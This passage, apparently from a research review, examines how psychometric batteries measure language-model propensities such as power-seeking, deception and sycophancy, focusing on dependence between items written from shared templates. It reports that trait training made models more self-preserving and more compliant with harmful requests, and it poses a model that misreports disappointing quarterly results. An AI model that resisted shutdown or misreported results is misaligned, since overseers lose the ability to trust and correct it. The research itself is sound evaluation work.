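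Jung and colleagues used only one kind of task for each subject, and the frequency of stereotyped words in letters is a narrow measure of sexism. A poor match between questionnaire and task could therefore be partly due to the task. Even so, neither consistent answers to reworded items nor plausible correlations between questionnaires revealed the mismatch.

### Factors in deliberately altered models

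All of these studies compared existing models, so they could not show whether changing one propensity would change another. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* by pushing a model towards one trait, such as narcissism, and measuring the effect on the other 23 traits in their battery. They used four methods: an instruction, examples in the prompt, training on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for expressing the trait.

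Each trait has its own file with a set of starting scenarios, a pair of instructions for producing high and low examples of the trait, and a scoring rubric. Language models used the file to generate the questions and example answers. Each trait has at least 100 test questions, and the total is 3,683. The traits don't share a common set of scenarios, so trait and template are confounded.

Hunter and colleagues tried to keep the traits separate. They scored every example answer on the rubrics of all the other traits and rejected questions whose high and low answers also differed clearly on more than one unintended trait. A language model rewrote the rejected questions. They also generated new questions, using the surviving ones as examples.

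This filter reduces overlap in content between traits, but it does not address shared templates. It is based on example answers rather than the responses of different models, so it cannot detect that some models react unusually to a setting. Generating replacements from the surviving questions may make the questions for a trait more alike. Because the filter removes questions that measure several traits, clear differences between the traits partly result from the filtering.

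The factor analysis used one score per trait, for 19 traits that have close counterparts in human psychology. As with the 37 behaviours, templates confined to one trait could not make different traits correlate. Hunter and colleagues found three factors, which together explained about half of the variance:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking
- agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness
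- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

The respondents in this analysis were altered versions of three models, with between 73 and 89 versions of each, and the researchers analysed each model separately. The correlations therefore depend on which traits the researchers chose to change and how they changed them, much as correlations between personas depend on the persona prompts.

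A few versions can strongly affect the correlation between two traits. Suppose the traits are unrelated in 77 of 85 versions, but both scores are three standard deviations higher in the other eight, which the researchers pushed towards one of the two traits. The traits would then correlate .43 across all 85 versions. This could happen if the example answers for narcissism also contained boasts about superintelligence. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never express only one trait, and that they can't fully separate the effects of the examples from those of training.

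Some of the researchers' evidence suggests that the example answers used in training don't fully explain the changes in other traits. Reinforcement learning used no example answers, yet the changes it produced in other traits correlated .42 with those from training on examples. Both methods, however, used the same trait definitions, training questions and judge. The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored every response and also supplied the rewards, so the training could have taught models to write responses that it generally scores highly. A second judge's scores for 1,200 responses correlated .92 with GPT-5.6-luna's, but the researchers compared the scores with human opinion only in spot checks.

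Training also changed the models in ways that had little to do with the intended trait. Scores shifted even when Hunter and colleagues trained a model on examples that targeted no particular trait. For the smaller instruction-tuned model, Qwen3.5-9B, the average shift across traits was towards its version from before instruction training. Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average change for each method before the factor analysis. This removes the change shared by all the trained versions, but if some drifted further than others, all the affected traits would still correlate.

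The three factors were very similar in all three models, with congruence coefficients of at least .92. But the models received the same questions, example answers and judge, and two of them were the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. An analysis of an earlier battery, with different traits and a different model, had produced six factors. The two analyses differed in too many ways to attribute the discrepancy to a single cause, but it is a reason not to assume that three factors would be found in language models generally.

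*Pressure Reveals Character* suggests that training one behaviour might improve others. In the experiment, untargeted traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one, and not always for the better. Training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience made them more self-preserving.

The effect of one trait on another was often stronger than the reverse effect. When models were trained on examples, the effect of trait A on trait B correlated only .18 with a prediction based on the effect of B on A. We would expect a closer match if both traits were expressions of one underlying disposition. Factor analysis can't reveal this asymmetry, because the correlation between A and B is the same in both directions.

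## How can dependence between items be detected?

A researcher can't tell from published alphas and averages which items depend on one another. That requires each respondent's score on every item and a record of which template produced each item. With these data, the simplest check uses only correlations and a random shuffle.

### Comparing correlations within and between templates

The power-seeking test has five templates of twenty items each. Each template has 190 pairs of items, so 950 of the test's 4,950 pairs share a template. The researcher correlates every pair across models, then averages the correlations separately for the 950 pairs that share a template and the 4,000 that don't. In the main example, the averages are .50 and .10. Under the variance model, the difference of .40 is an estimate of b, the share of an item's variance due to the reaction to its template.

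Some gap will appear by chance even if the templates have no effect. A t-test on the 4,950 correlations would give far too small a p-value, because each item appears in 99 pairs and all the correlations come from the same models. A permutation test avoids this problem. The researcher leaves the responses as they are, shuffles the template labels among the 100 items so that each label still has twenty, and recalculates the gap. Doing this 999 times shows how large the gap tends to be when the labels are assigned at random. If none of the 999 shuffled gaps is as large as the real one, the p-value is 1/1,000.

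The test works even with few models. With 24, the shuffled gaps in the main example would have a standard deviation of only about .01, so a true gap of .03 would usually be significant. The test is this sensitive because it averages over hundreds of pairs, which also means it can't identify the pairs responsible for the gap.

When items share several features, the researcher can shuffle one feature while holding the others fixed. GPT-4o wrote the items in Romero and colleagues' battery three at a time, and items from the same response may be alike only because they share a context and a side of the scale. If a bank of 420 items is spread evenly over ten contexts and two sides, each combination has 21 items from seven responses. Shuffling the response labels only within these combinations compares 420 pairs from the same response with 3,780 pairs that share just the context and the side. If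 the pairs from the same response are still more alike, the difference comes from writing the items together. The test requires a record of which items GPT-4o wrote together.

### Q3, the correlation between residuals

Two items can correlate strongly because both are good measures of the disposition. To find pairs that agree more than the disposition can explain, researchers often use Q3, a statistic that the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. The calculation has five steps:

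1. Fit a measurement model, such as a one-factor model or an item response model, to all the items.
2. Use the fitted model to estimate each respondent's level on the disposition.
3. Work out the score that the fitted model predicts for each respondent on each item, and subtract it from the actual score. The difference is the residual.
4. Correlate the residuals of each pair of items across respondents. This correlation is the pair's Q3.
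5. Subtract the average Q3 of all pairs, which gives the adjusted Q3.

In the earlier example of two server scenarios, 30% of the models at one level of power-seeking chose the power-seeking option in each scenario. A model that chooses it has a residual of .70 on that item, and a model that doesn't has a residual of −.30. If 20% of the models choose it in both scenarios, instead of the 9% that local independence implies, the correlation between the residuals is (.20 − .09)/.21, or .52.

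The fifth step is necessary because residuals tend to correlate negatively even when the items are locally independent. The estimate in step 2 comes from the same responses as the residuals, so a respondent who scores above the prediction on one item has to score below the prediction on others. With k locally independent items, the average Q3 is about −1/(k − 1), which is −.11 for ten items and −.01 for 100.

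In the main example, using the total score to estimate power-seeking gives a Q3 of .39 for pairs of items that share a template and −.10 for pairs that don't. Holding power-seeking itself fixed would give .44 and zero. The values differ because the total score also includes the template reactions, so removing the score from the responses also removes some of the dependence.

### Why there is no fixed cut-off

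Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found Q3 cut-offs from .1 to .7 in published work, often with no indication of where they came from. To see what Q3 values occur by chance, they simulated tests without local dependence. They generated 10,000 datasets for each of 204 combinations of number of items, number of respondents, response format and average trait level.

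The largest Q3 in a dataset tended to be higher with more items and lower with more respondents, so no single cut-off suits every test. Longer tests have more pairs, and so more chances for an extreme value, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the cut-off for a single pair chosen in advance also rose with test length. Subtracting the average Q3 made the results more stable. Christensen and colleagues simulated tests with 10 to 20 items and 200 to 1,000 respondents. In those conditions, a pair more than .2 above the average seemed to indicate dependence, and a pair more than .3 above it was unlikely to be independent. A test of 24 models on 100 items has far fewer respondents and far more items.

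One recommended way to find a threshold for each dataset is a parametric bootstrap. The researcher fits a model that assumes no local dependence and uses its estimates to simulate thousands of datasets of the same size. The researcher then analyzes each simulated dataset in the same way as the real one and records its largest adjusted Q3. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these largest values exceed.

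Christensen and colleagues applied this to teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine items about hyperactivity and impulsivity. The largest Q3, .34, was between "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn". Subtracting the average Q3 of −.12 gives an adjusted value of .46, well above the bootstrap threshold of .26.

The threshold is much lower for a pair chosen before looking at the data. In the same dataset, it was about .06 for the unadjusted Q3 of a single chosen pair, compared with .19 for the largest among all 36 pairs. Researchers who know which items share a template can also choose pairs in advance, though they have 950 rather than one. They can cover all 950 in a single test by averaging Q3 over them and shuffling the template labels as before.

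A high Q3 doesn't make an item redundant. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* describes a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer. Its highest adjusted Q3, .70, was between the items on numbness at rest and numbness during activity. The researchers reviewed the content of both items and concluded that the items were related but distinct.

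### Judging single pairs with 24 models

With 24 models, a residual correlation has a standard error of about .22. Among 4,950 unrelated pairs of items, about 860 would exceed .20 by chance, and the largest would be around .67. A pair with a true residual correlation of .44, as in the main example, would exceed .67 only about one time in sixteen. The bootstrap would set a suitably high threshold, but that threshold would miss most of the dependent pairs.

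Repeated runs don't solve this, because they don't add models. Persona prompts can supply hundreds of respondents, but if they all come from one model, the analysis shows only how reactions to templates vary between personas. If the model reacts to a template the same way under every persona, that reaction is constant across respondents and can't affect the correlations between items.

Researchers can test whether a planned analysis would detect dependence by simulating data that contain it. *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics*, a guide to software for the statistical language R, simulates 500 respondents and ten items, makes the response to one item depend partly on the response to another, and calculates the adjusted Q3. The same exercise with 24 respondents and 100 items would show how often the method misses a template effect of a given size.

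### Modification indices

Researchers who use factor analysis can look for dependence with modification indices. The modification index for a pair of items estimates how much the model's fit, measured by chi-square, would improve if the two items' errors could correlate. If the errors are uncorrelated, the index exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The expected parameter change estimates how large the error correlation would be.

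Researchers need both numbers because the index depends heavily on sample size. It is roughly the number of respondents times the squared residual correlation. With 24 models, a residual correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant, while with 3,000 models .04 is enough. Among 4,950 pairs, about 250 would pass the 5% threshold by chance. The indices also apply only while the rest of the model stays as it is, so allowing one pair of errors to correlate can change the indices of many other pairs.

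Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used these statistics on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with results for over 4,000 models on six capability benchmarks. They repeatedly sampled items from each benchmark, fitted six factor structures, and averaged the expected parameter changes over the samples to see which residual correlations recurred. They report that simulations support using modification indices with at least 200 respondents and up to about 50 items. Each of their analyses had around 3,000 models as respondents.

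Some pairs of items remained dependent even under the best-fitting structures. Hardy and colleagues preferred a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. The correlations it predicted typically differed from the observed ones by .12, and by convention a good fit means .08 or less. Hardy and colleagues conclude that models share behaviours unrelated to the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure, which could undermine the use of benchmarks for measurement.

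They also refitted the structures after randomly reassigning items to benchmarks. The more flexible structures still fitted well, so their good fit to the real data was only weak evidence that the benchmark labels mattered. The same control would be useful for a propensity battery. If a model with a factor for each template fits almost as well when the researcher assigns items to templates at random, its fit is only weak evidence that the templates matter.

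### Unique variable analysis

Unique variable analysis looks for items that are nearly interchangeable. It treats the items as a network in which the link between two items is their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other items. It then calculates the weighted topological overlap of each pair, which is high when two items have a strong link to each other and similar links to the rest. With aᵢⱼ for the link between items i and j, and sᵢ for the sum of item i's links, ignoring their signs,

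overlap = (aᵢⱼ + Σ aᵢᵤaᵤⱼ) / (min(sᵢ, sⱼ) + 1 − |aᵢⱼ|)

where the sum runs over every other item u. Researchers commonly flag pairs with an overlap above .25.

The method is good at finding near-duplicates but can miss large templates completely. Suppose the 100 power-seeking items came from fifty templates of two items each, with a = .10 and b = .40 as before. Two items from the same template would have a partial correlation of .45 and an overlap of .31, so the analysis would flag all fifty pairs. If the items came from five templates of twenty items each, the ordinary correlation within templates would still be .50, but the partial correlation would be only .05, because the other eighteen variants account for nearly everything that two variants share. The overlap would also be .05, and the analysis would flag nothing.

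Small samples make this worse. Researchers usually estimate the network with a penalty that sets weak links to zero. With 24 models and 100 items, that penalty would remove most links. Unique variable analysis is therefore best suited to batteries with hundreds of respondents and only a few items per template.

### Low dependence in capability benchmarks

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the largest published Q3 analysis of language models, found little dependence between items in five capability benchmarks. It calculated adjusted Q3 after fitting an item response model to the results of thousands of models.

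| Benchmark | Subject | Models | Pairs above .20 | Pairs above .30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3,775 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 4,680 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 3,467 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| ARC | Science | 3,747 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 4,635 | 2.1% | 0.6% |

With this many models, the standard error of a residual correlation is below .02, so the low percentages are not due to a lack of data. Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and they suggest that shared templates or topics explain the exceptions. Dependence at this level would hardly affect alpha. If 100 items have an average correlation of .10, adding .25 to the correlations of 1% of the pairs raises alpha by about .002.

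This is good evidence that large sets of items can be nearly free of strong pairwise dependence, even when language models are the respondents. It is compatible with Hardy and colleagues' findings because, with thousands of models, a residual correlation can be too small to matter in practice but still appear consistently in every analysis. The two studies also used different benchmarks, and Hardy and colleagues looked at relationships between benchmarks as well as within them.

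Dependence between items is probably greater in propensity batteries than in benchmarks. Pairs of items from the same template make up 19% of all pairs in the power-seeking test, whereas benchmark questions usually come from many writers or sources. The models in the benchmark study also ranged from nearly random to highly capable, so ability could explain much of the variation in their answers. Models may differ much less in a propensity, so their reactions to particular scenarios could explain more of the variation.

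Before fitting the model, Li and colleagues also removed items that correlated less than .1 with the total score. This is sensible when building an efficient test, but it discards items that mostly measure something else.

TruthfulQA has the highest percentages in the table. It tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions and is probably the closest of the five benchmarks to a propensity test. But five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and even in TruthfulQA about 98% of pairs were below .20. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong answers for every item by the same process. Q3 can't detect an influence that all items share equally, so the HellaSwag result isn't good evidence that machine-written material is harmless.

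### Does similar wording predict dependence?

If similar wording causes dependence, pairs of items with more similar text should have higher residual correlations (Q3). To test this, a researcher can calculate text similarity and Q3 for every pair and correlate the two across pairs. Word overlap, embeddings or a language model's ratings can all measure text similarity. A regression of Q3 on text similarity and whether the two items share a template shows whether wording matters beyond the template.

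The usual standard errors are again too small, because each item appears in many pairs. The researcher can instead shuffle the items in the table of similarities, moving each item's row and column together, and recalculate the relationship. Repeating this gives a reference distribution, as shuffling did for the template labels.

In *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026) compared three measures of similarity, using 35,278 people's answers to a 36-item questionnaire about anxiety and avoidance in romantic relationships. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each of the 630 pairs of items on similarity of structure (such as sentence form and vocabulary) and meaning (such as theme and emotional tone). The combined score gave meaning a weight of .7.

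| Measure of similarity | Rank correlation with residual correlations |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4's ratings | .50 |
| Cosine similarity of word counts | .06 |
| BLEU (overlap of short word sequences) | −.10 |

Huang and colleagues interpret the .50 as strong evidence that the ratings capture incidental similarity, meaning similarity in features unrelated to the trait. However, they appear to have fitted a model with only one trait, although the questionnaire measures two. The residuals of two anxiety items would then correlate because both measure anxiety, and a language model would also rate those items as similar in meaning.

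One of their examples suggests that this happened. Claude gave a low score for meaning to a pair of items about feeling nervous when partners get too close and feeling frustrated when a partner is not around enough. It explained that the first reflects avoidance and the second anxious attachment. The questionnaire is meant to distinguish these two traits, so the ratings partly measure the same thing it does. Fitting a two-trait model, or comparing only pairs from the same scale, would show how much of the .50 remains.

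Huang and colleagues calculated cosine similarity from counts of the words in each item, which miss most similarities between differently worded sentences, so their result shouldn't discourage researchers from using embeddings. A modern embedding might do better, though it would also mix the trait with incidental features.

A single correlation between similarity and Q3 could hide a nonlinear relationship, such as one where moderately similar items are independent but near-duplicates are strongly dependent. A researcher can instead sort the pairs into bands of low, medium and high similarity and calculate the average Q3 in each. A parametric bootstrap then gives the range expected in each band if the items are locally independent. If only the highest band's average is above its range, the dependence is confined to near-duplicates.

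Bands are particularly useful for rubrics, in which a language model judges a response against a list of criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats each criterion as an item and estimates a response's quality from the pattern of yes-or-no verdicts. The model assumes local independence, so if one criterion is whether a medical answer mentions side effects and another is whether it warns of adverse reactions, the estimate counts nearly the same evidence twice.

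Each prompt in their study has its own rubric, and they stored 48 responses per prompt for several of their analyses. A residual correlation from 48 responses has a standard error of about .15, so a single pair of criteria is hard to judge, but averaging the correlations across many rubrics within a band reduces the noise. Many criteria would contribute nothing to that average. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, had the same verdict for every response in a group.

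### Dependence that residuals hide

Dependence between items from the same template can go undetected when that template supplies many of the items. Suppose the server template supplies 60 of the 100 power-seeking items and four other templates supply ten each, with a = .10 and b = .40 for every item. The reaction to servers then strongly influences the total score. If the researcher uses the total to estimate power-seeking, calculating residuals removes most of that reaction along with the disposition.

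| Pairs of items | Ordinary correlation | Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the server template | .50 | .09 |
| Both from the same smaller template | .50 | .46 |
| One server item and one other item | .10 | −.12 |
| From two different smaller templates | .10 | .02 |

Models react equally strongly to all five templates, but someone who looked only at Q3 would attribute the dependence to the four smaller ones. A fitted one-factor model would hide even more of the dependence, because it can give the server items higher loadings than the rest. The ordinary correlations still show the dependence, so they are worth comparing first.

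The researcher can also estimate each model's power-seeking from the 40 items outside the server template, then calculate the residuals of the server items, which now correlate .48. This slightly overstates the dependence, because 40 items measure power-seeking imperfectly and some of it stays in the residuals. Without any shared reaction to servers, the correlation would be about .06. The method requires several templates and works poorly if the remaining ones contain too few items to estimate the disposition.

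None of these analyses can detect a method factor that affects every item equally, because its effect becomes part of the estimated disposition and does not appear in the residuals.

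## When is shared variance part of the disposition?

Finding that items from a template share extra variance does not settle whether to treat that variance as error. Items that measure one thing ought to resemble each other, so an analyst who removes what they share may also remove the disposition. The objection has three steps:

1. Items that measure the same disposition should correlate.
2. Items from one template correlate especially strongly because they are especially good measures of the disposition.
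3. Removing what those items share therefore makes the test worse.

Items should correlate if a single disposition influences all the answers. *Being Inconsistent About Consistency* points out that some questionnaires are not built this way, but anxiety inventories are, and so are most propensity tests. Higher correlations are not always better, however. Clark and Watson (1995), in *Constructing Validity*, recommend an average correlation of .15 to .20 for a broad trait such as extraversion, and perhaps .40 to .50 for a narrow one such as talkativeness. They also want nearly all the individual correlations to be close to the average. The power-seeking test has a suitable average for a broad trait, .177, but its correlations are .50 within templates and .10 between them.

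The weakest step is the explanation of why items from one template correlate so strongly. Clark and Watson give the example of three statements about feeling uncomfortable at parties, uneasy at large gatherings and anxious at big social events. Nearly everyone will agree with all three or with none, so the three together reveal little more than one would. Boyle (1991), in *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, objects to the term "internal consistency" because a high value may only mean that the items repeat the same question in different words. In the abstract for a reprint, Boyle (2012) rejects another psychologist's advice to maximise internal consistency and argues that there is an optimal range.

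*Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory 'Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice' (KAP) Scale* describes a questionnaire on dental technicians' attitudes to environmentally friendly work. Four reverse-worded items formed a separate factor, which the researchers attributed to the wording, so they dropped the items. The remaining items had an alpha of .984. But the dropped items were about the cost and inconvenience of green practice, so the scale no longer covered that subject. Because these items shared both a subject and a style of wording, either could have produced the separate factor.

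### Bloated specifics

The psychologist Raymond Cattell used the term "bloated specific" for a narrow subject that looks like a broad trait because a test repeats it. In factor analysis, the specific part of an item is whatever it measures reliably but doesn't share with the other items. If a test has only one item about parties, a person's feelings about parties belong to that item's specific part. If the researcher adds nineteen paraphrases, all twenty items measure those feelings, and factor analysis finds a factor even though the respondents haven't changed.

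Twenty variants of the server scenario likewise produce a factor that reflects a model's reaction to servers. That factor is real, but "power-seeking" is too broad a name for it.

### The attenuation paradox

In 1954 Jane Loevinger, another psychologist, described a related problem that she called the attenuation paradox, in which raising the correlations between items beyond a certain point can make a test less valid. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the idea to work in the 1940s on pass-or-fail questions of equal difficulty. If such questions correlated perfectly, anyone who passed one would pass them all, so everyone would score either zero or full marks, and the test could not rank people within either group.

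Suppose a test has 100 questions, half of the people pass each one, and ability follows a normal distribution. In a standard model of such a test, an average correlation of .23 between questions gives an alpha of .97, and the total score correlates .97 with ability. If the average correlation between questions rises to .59, alpha rises to .99, but the total score's correlation with ability falls to .93. If the questions correlate perfectly, alpha is 1, but the total score correlates only .80 with ability.

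Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure of validity here because the relationship is curved. With a suitable measure, the paradox still occurs but over a smaller range. He also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox affects real achievement and aptitude tests. Propensity tests may come closer to the extreme, because a model can easily give the same answer to all twenty variants of a scenario.

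Later writers also use the name for the narrowing of a test's content. Clark and Watson imagine two scales for negative emotion. One asks about feeling scared, angry, guilty, sad and scornful, and the other about feeling scared, fearful, anxious, worried and nervous. The second scale would have a higher alpha but would mostly measure fear. In *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) argue that choosing items for their high correlations causes such narrowing, and recommend choosing them for coverage as well as consistency.

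Narrow content can make a test worse at predicting an outcome. If k items of equal variance have an average correlation of r with one another and c with the outcome, their total correlates with the outcome at

validity = kc / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Raising r while c stays the same lowers the result. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, illustrated this with 242 patients' answers to ten items about depression. They chose five items to maximise alpha and five to maximise the correlation with a clinical diagnosis. Only one item was in both sets. Assuming equal item variances, the published correlations give these results:

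| Items chosen for | Average correlation between items | Alpha | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High alpha | .44 | .80 | .33 |
| Prediction | .25 | .63 | .39 |

The five items' correlations with the diagnosis add up to 1.24 in both sets, so the difference in prediction comes entirely from how strongly the items correlate with one another. Some of the advantage is probably due to chance, because Smits and colleagues chose the items using the same patients.

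Agreement between items is not harmful in itself. Items that measure a disposition better usually correlate more strongly with one another and with outcomes that depend on it. In a version of the power-seeking test where the disposition and the template reaction each account for 10% of an item's variance, alpha is .93 and the total score correlates .88 with power-seeking. Raising the disposition's share to 40% increases alpha to .99 and the correlation to .97. Raising the template reaction's share to 40% instead, as in the original test, also increases alpha, to .96, but lowers the correlation to .74.

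### Narrow dispositions can matter

A reaction to one template can still matter. Suppose a model reliably misreports results when it has to tell a manager about a disappointing quarter, but is honest everywhere else. A company that wants to use it for quarterly reports should know this.

Research on human personality offers some support for measuring narrow traits. In *The Impact of Personality in the Selection of Teacher Students*, a narrow trait, career commitment, was the only trait that remained a significant predictor of satisfaction with the course. However, academic achievement correlated with broad traits such as conscientiousness, and its correlations with narrow traits were negligible. *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* found that factors for particular groups of symptoms had poor reliability once the general factor was removed.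 But these factors related to diagnoses in a different pattern from the general factor, so discarding them would have lost information.

According to Cortina (1993), the right reliability estimate depends on which sources of variance the researcher considers relevant. Similarly, whether a narrow trait is useful depends on what someone wants to predict. *Item Selection as the Cause and Solution to Validity Problems in Psychology* therefore recommends defining the full range of possible items before choosing any. For a test of deception, a researcher would decide at this stage whether the score should measure deception in quarterly reports, in all workplace reports or in general.

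### One test and two claims

Suppose a deception test includes twenty variants of the quarterly report item. General deceptiveness accounts for 10% of each item's variance, a specific readiness to misreport results for 40%, and error for the rest. The twenty items correlate .50 with one another, and their alpha is .95.

Of the 210 units of variance in the twenty-item total, 40 come from general deceptiveness, 160 from the specific tendency and 10 from error. The first two sources, 95% of the variance, are relevant to a claim that some models are more likely to misreport quarterly results, but only the first, 19%, is relevant to a claim that some models are more deceptive in general. If a model scores two standard deviations above average, we would expect it to score about 1.9 standard deviations above average on twenty new variants, but to be only about 0.9 above average in general deceptiveness.

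Adding four other scenarios with twenty items each helps with the general claim but not with the narrow one.

| Score | Correlation with misreporting quarterly results | Correlation with deceptiveness in general |
|---|---|---|
| 20 quarterly report items | .98 | .44 |
| 100 items from five scenarios | .59 | .74 |

The longer test measures general deceptiveness better but misreporting much worse. Taking out the reaction to the quarterly report would remove error from a score for general deceptiveness, but it would remove most of the signal from a score for misreporting.

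Researchers can't fix every bloated specific by giving it a narrower name, though. If all twenty variants involve the same sales team and the same three answer options, even a claim about quarterly reports goes beyond the evidence, because the models might be reacting to the team or the options. To support the narrow claim, the items need to differ in everything that the claim treats as unimportant.

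### Telling a disposition from a reaction to the format

Three observations can help distinguish a general disposition from a narrow one and from a reaction to the way the items are written. Each explanation predicts a different pattern for the quarterly report items.

| Explanation | After a change of template | Unrelated items in the same template | Behaviour outside the format |
|---|---|---|---|
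| General deceptiveness | The tendency persists | Little correlation with the deception items | Predicts deception in many settings |
| Readiness to misreport results | The tendency persists only if the new items also involve reporting results | Little correlation with the deception items | Predicts misreporting in real reports |
| Reaction to the format | The tendency disappears if the format changes | Clear correlation with the deception items | Predicts little |

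A researcher can test whether the tendency persists across templates by rewriting the items in a new template and comparing each model's scores on the two versions. In the example, scores from the quarterly report and from a different scenario would correlate at only .19. The correlation would be .95 if general deceptiveness accounted for everything the quarterly report items share. Changing one feature at a time is more informative. For example, keeping the report but replacing the answer format separates a narrow disposition from a reaction to the format.

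*Construct-irrelevant item attributes* lists features that a writer can vary while still measuring the same trait, such as whether an item describes a particular action or a general characteristic. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the test is claimed to measure. Moving a question from quarterly reports to job interviews doesn't change what a test of general deception measures, but it does change what a test of deception in quarterly reports measures.

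The researcher can also put unrelated content into the same template. For example, the assistant might choose between a chart and a table to present accurate results. If models' choices correlate with their answers to the deception items, the template probably produces a response habit, such as favouring the first option. A correlation among the chart items alone would not show this, since some models may prefer charts. Later work on control scales also has to establish that the content is unrelated before relying on it.

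In human questionnaires, item wording can make traits with different content correlate. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* attributes a factor spanning several personality traits to items phrased in terms of competence. The evidence covers only a few inventories, but one of them was important in developing the five-factor model of personality.

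Finally, the variance that items share should predict behaviour outside their format. For the narrow claim, one could check whether models misstate figures when they write a full quarterly report from raw data. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensity estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This is encouraging, but they had pushed the models towards one end or the other of each propensity, which makes differences easier to predict than those between ordinary models.

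A failure to predict is harder to interpret, because the outcome may be noisy or concern a different situation from the test. Success can also mislead if the same language model judges both the test and the outcome, so it is better to use a countable outcome, such as the number of misstated figures.

### Distinct modes behind similar sycophantic answers

A language model's internal states can complicate the question further. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy. They proposed three modes: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a persona prompt for one of the modes or a neutral prompt.

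The answers were hard to tell apart by their text alone. A language-model judge that saw only the text chose the correct one of five conditions (the three modes, a neutral prompt and an anti-sycophancy control) 57.8% of the time. It recognised conflict avoidance in only 18.7% of cases, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. Jain and colleagues then trained simple classifiers (probes) on the model's activations, which are the internal values it computes while processing text. From layer 14 onwards, the probes identified the modes with 100% accuracy.

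The perfect accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that a sycophancy score adds up three different dispositions. Each mode had its own persona prompt, so a probe might just detect that prompt. Without personas, probes still reached 96.7%, but the situations then had to differ between modes. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting regularities in the situations' text, which would be a template effect inside the model.

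They also applied probes across the two kinds of prompt, which is a change of template. Accuracy was limited at first, but reached 81.7% at layer 22 after they removed a constant difference associated with the personas. This is better evidence that the modes are more than particular wordings, although both kinds of prompt came from the same three descriptions and could share vocabulary. Personas unrelated to sycophancy, such as a cheerful chef and a nervous accountant, would be a useful control, because if probes separated them just as easily, separability would be little evidence about sycophancy.

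The modes also shared the direction of their largest internal difference from the neutral condition, and they differed from one another mainly in smaller components. For a claim about how often a model agrees with false statements, this shared part is signal, whatever produces it. Jain and colleagues argue that the modes may need different remedies, in which case a developer fixing the behaviour would need a separate score for each mode. They did not test whether training against one mode leaves the others in place.

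The study also doesn't show whether sycophancy items would correlate across models, because it used only one. Even if every model had three internal modes, the models most easily swayed by flattery could also be the ones most easily swayed by the threat of conflict, and a single score would then rank them well. But if flattery swayed some models and the threat of conflict swayed others, two models with the same total could have opposite weaknesses. Researchers would need to test many models under both kinds of pressure to find out which is the case.

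## How should an existing battery be scored and reported?

Researchers who can't write new items can still find out how well an existing battery supports a claim about the disposition. They need each model's score on every item and a record of which template each item came from. They also have to decide which features of the templates the claim should generalise over. The basic calculation takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet.

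### Alpha over template totals

The simplest correction is to add up the items within each template and treat each sum as a single item. The 100 columns of scores in the power-seeking test then become five. With a = .10 and b = .40, as before, each template total has a variance of 210, and the variance of the grand total is still 1,850. Alpha over the five template totals is therefore

α = 5/4 × (1 − 1,050/1,850) = .54

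Computing alpha over the five template totals instead of the 100 items lowers the estimate of reliability from .96 to .54, but doesn't change the models' total scores or their order. A model's reaction to servers affects twenty items but only one template total, so it counts as agreement when alpha is computed over items and as error when it is computed over totals.

If a = 0, template-level alpha should be zero, but in a sample of 24 models it would be negative about half the time and exceed .45 about one time in forty.

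Omega hierarchical is also .54 in the main example. The two coefficients agree because the templates are equally long and power-seeking affects every item equally. In the version of the test with 60 server items and ten items from each of four other templates, alpha is .97 over items and .28 over template totals, while the disposition's share is 38%. The researcher can improve this score by averaging the items within each template before combining the templates, so that the server template counts no more than the others. The disposition's share then rises to 53%, and alpha over the five averages is also .53.

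*On the Inappropriateness of Using Items to Calculate Total Scale Score Reliability* recommends omega hierarchical for the total of a multidimensional scale, or alpha calculated over subscales if omega hierarchical isn't available. The paper's subscales measure different dimensions, but the same reasoning applies to templates.

The groups must be large enough to keep dependent items together. Suppose the ten contexts in one of Romero and colleagues' 420-item banks affect models' responses as strongly as the templates do in the main example.

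| Unit of analysis | Number of units | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Single item | 420 | .99 |
| Three items written together | 140 | .97 |
| Context | 10 | .71 |

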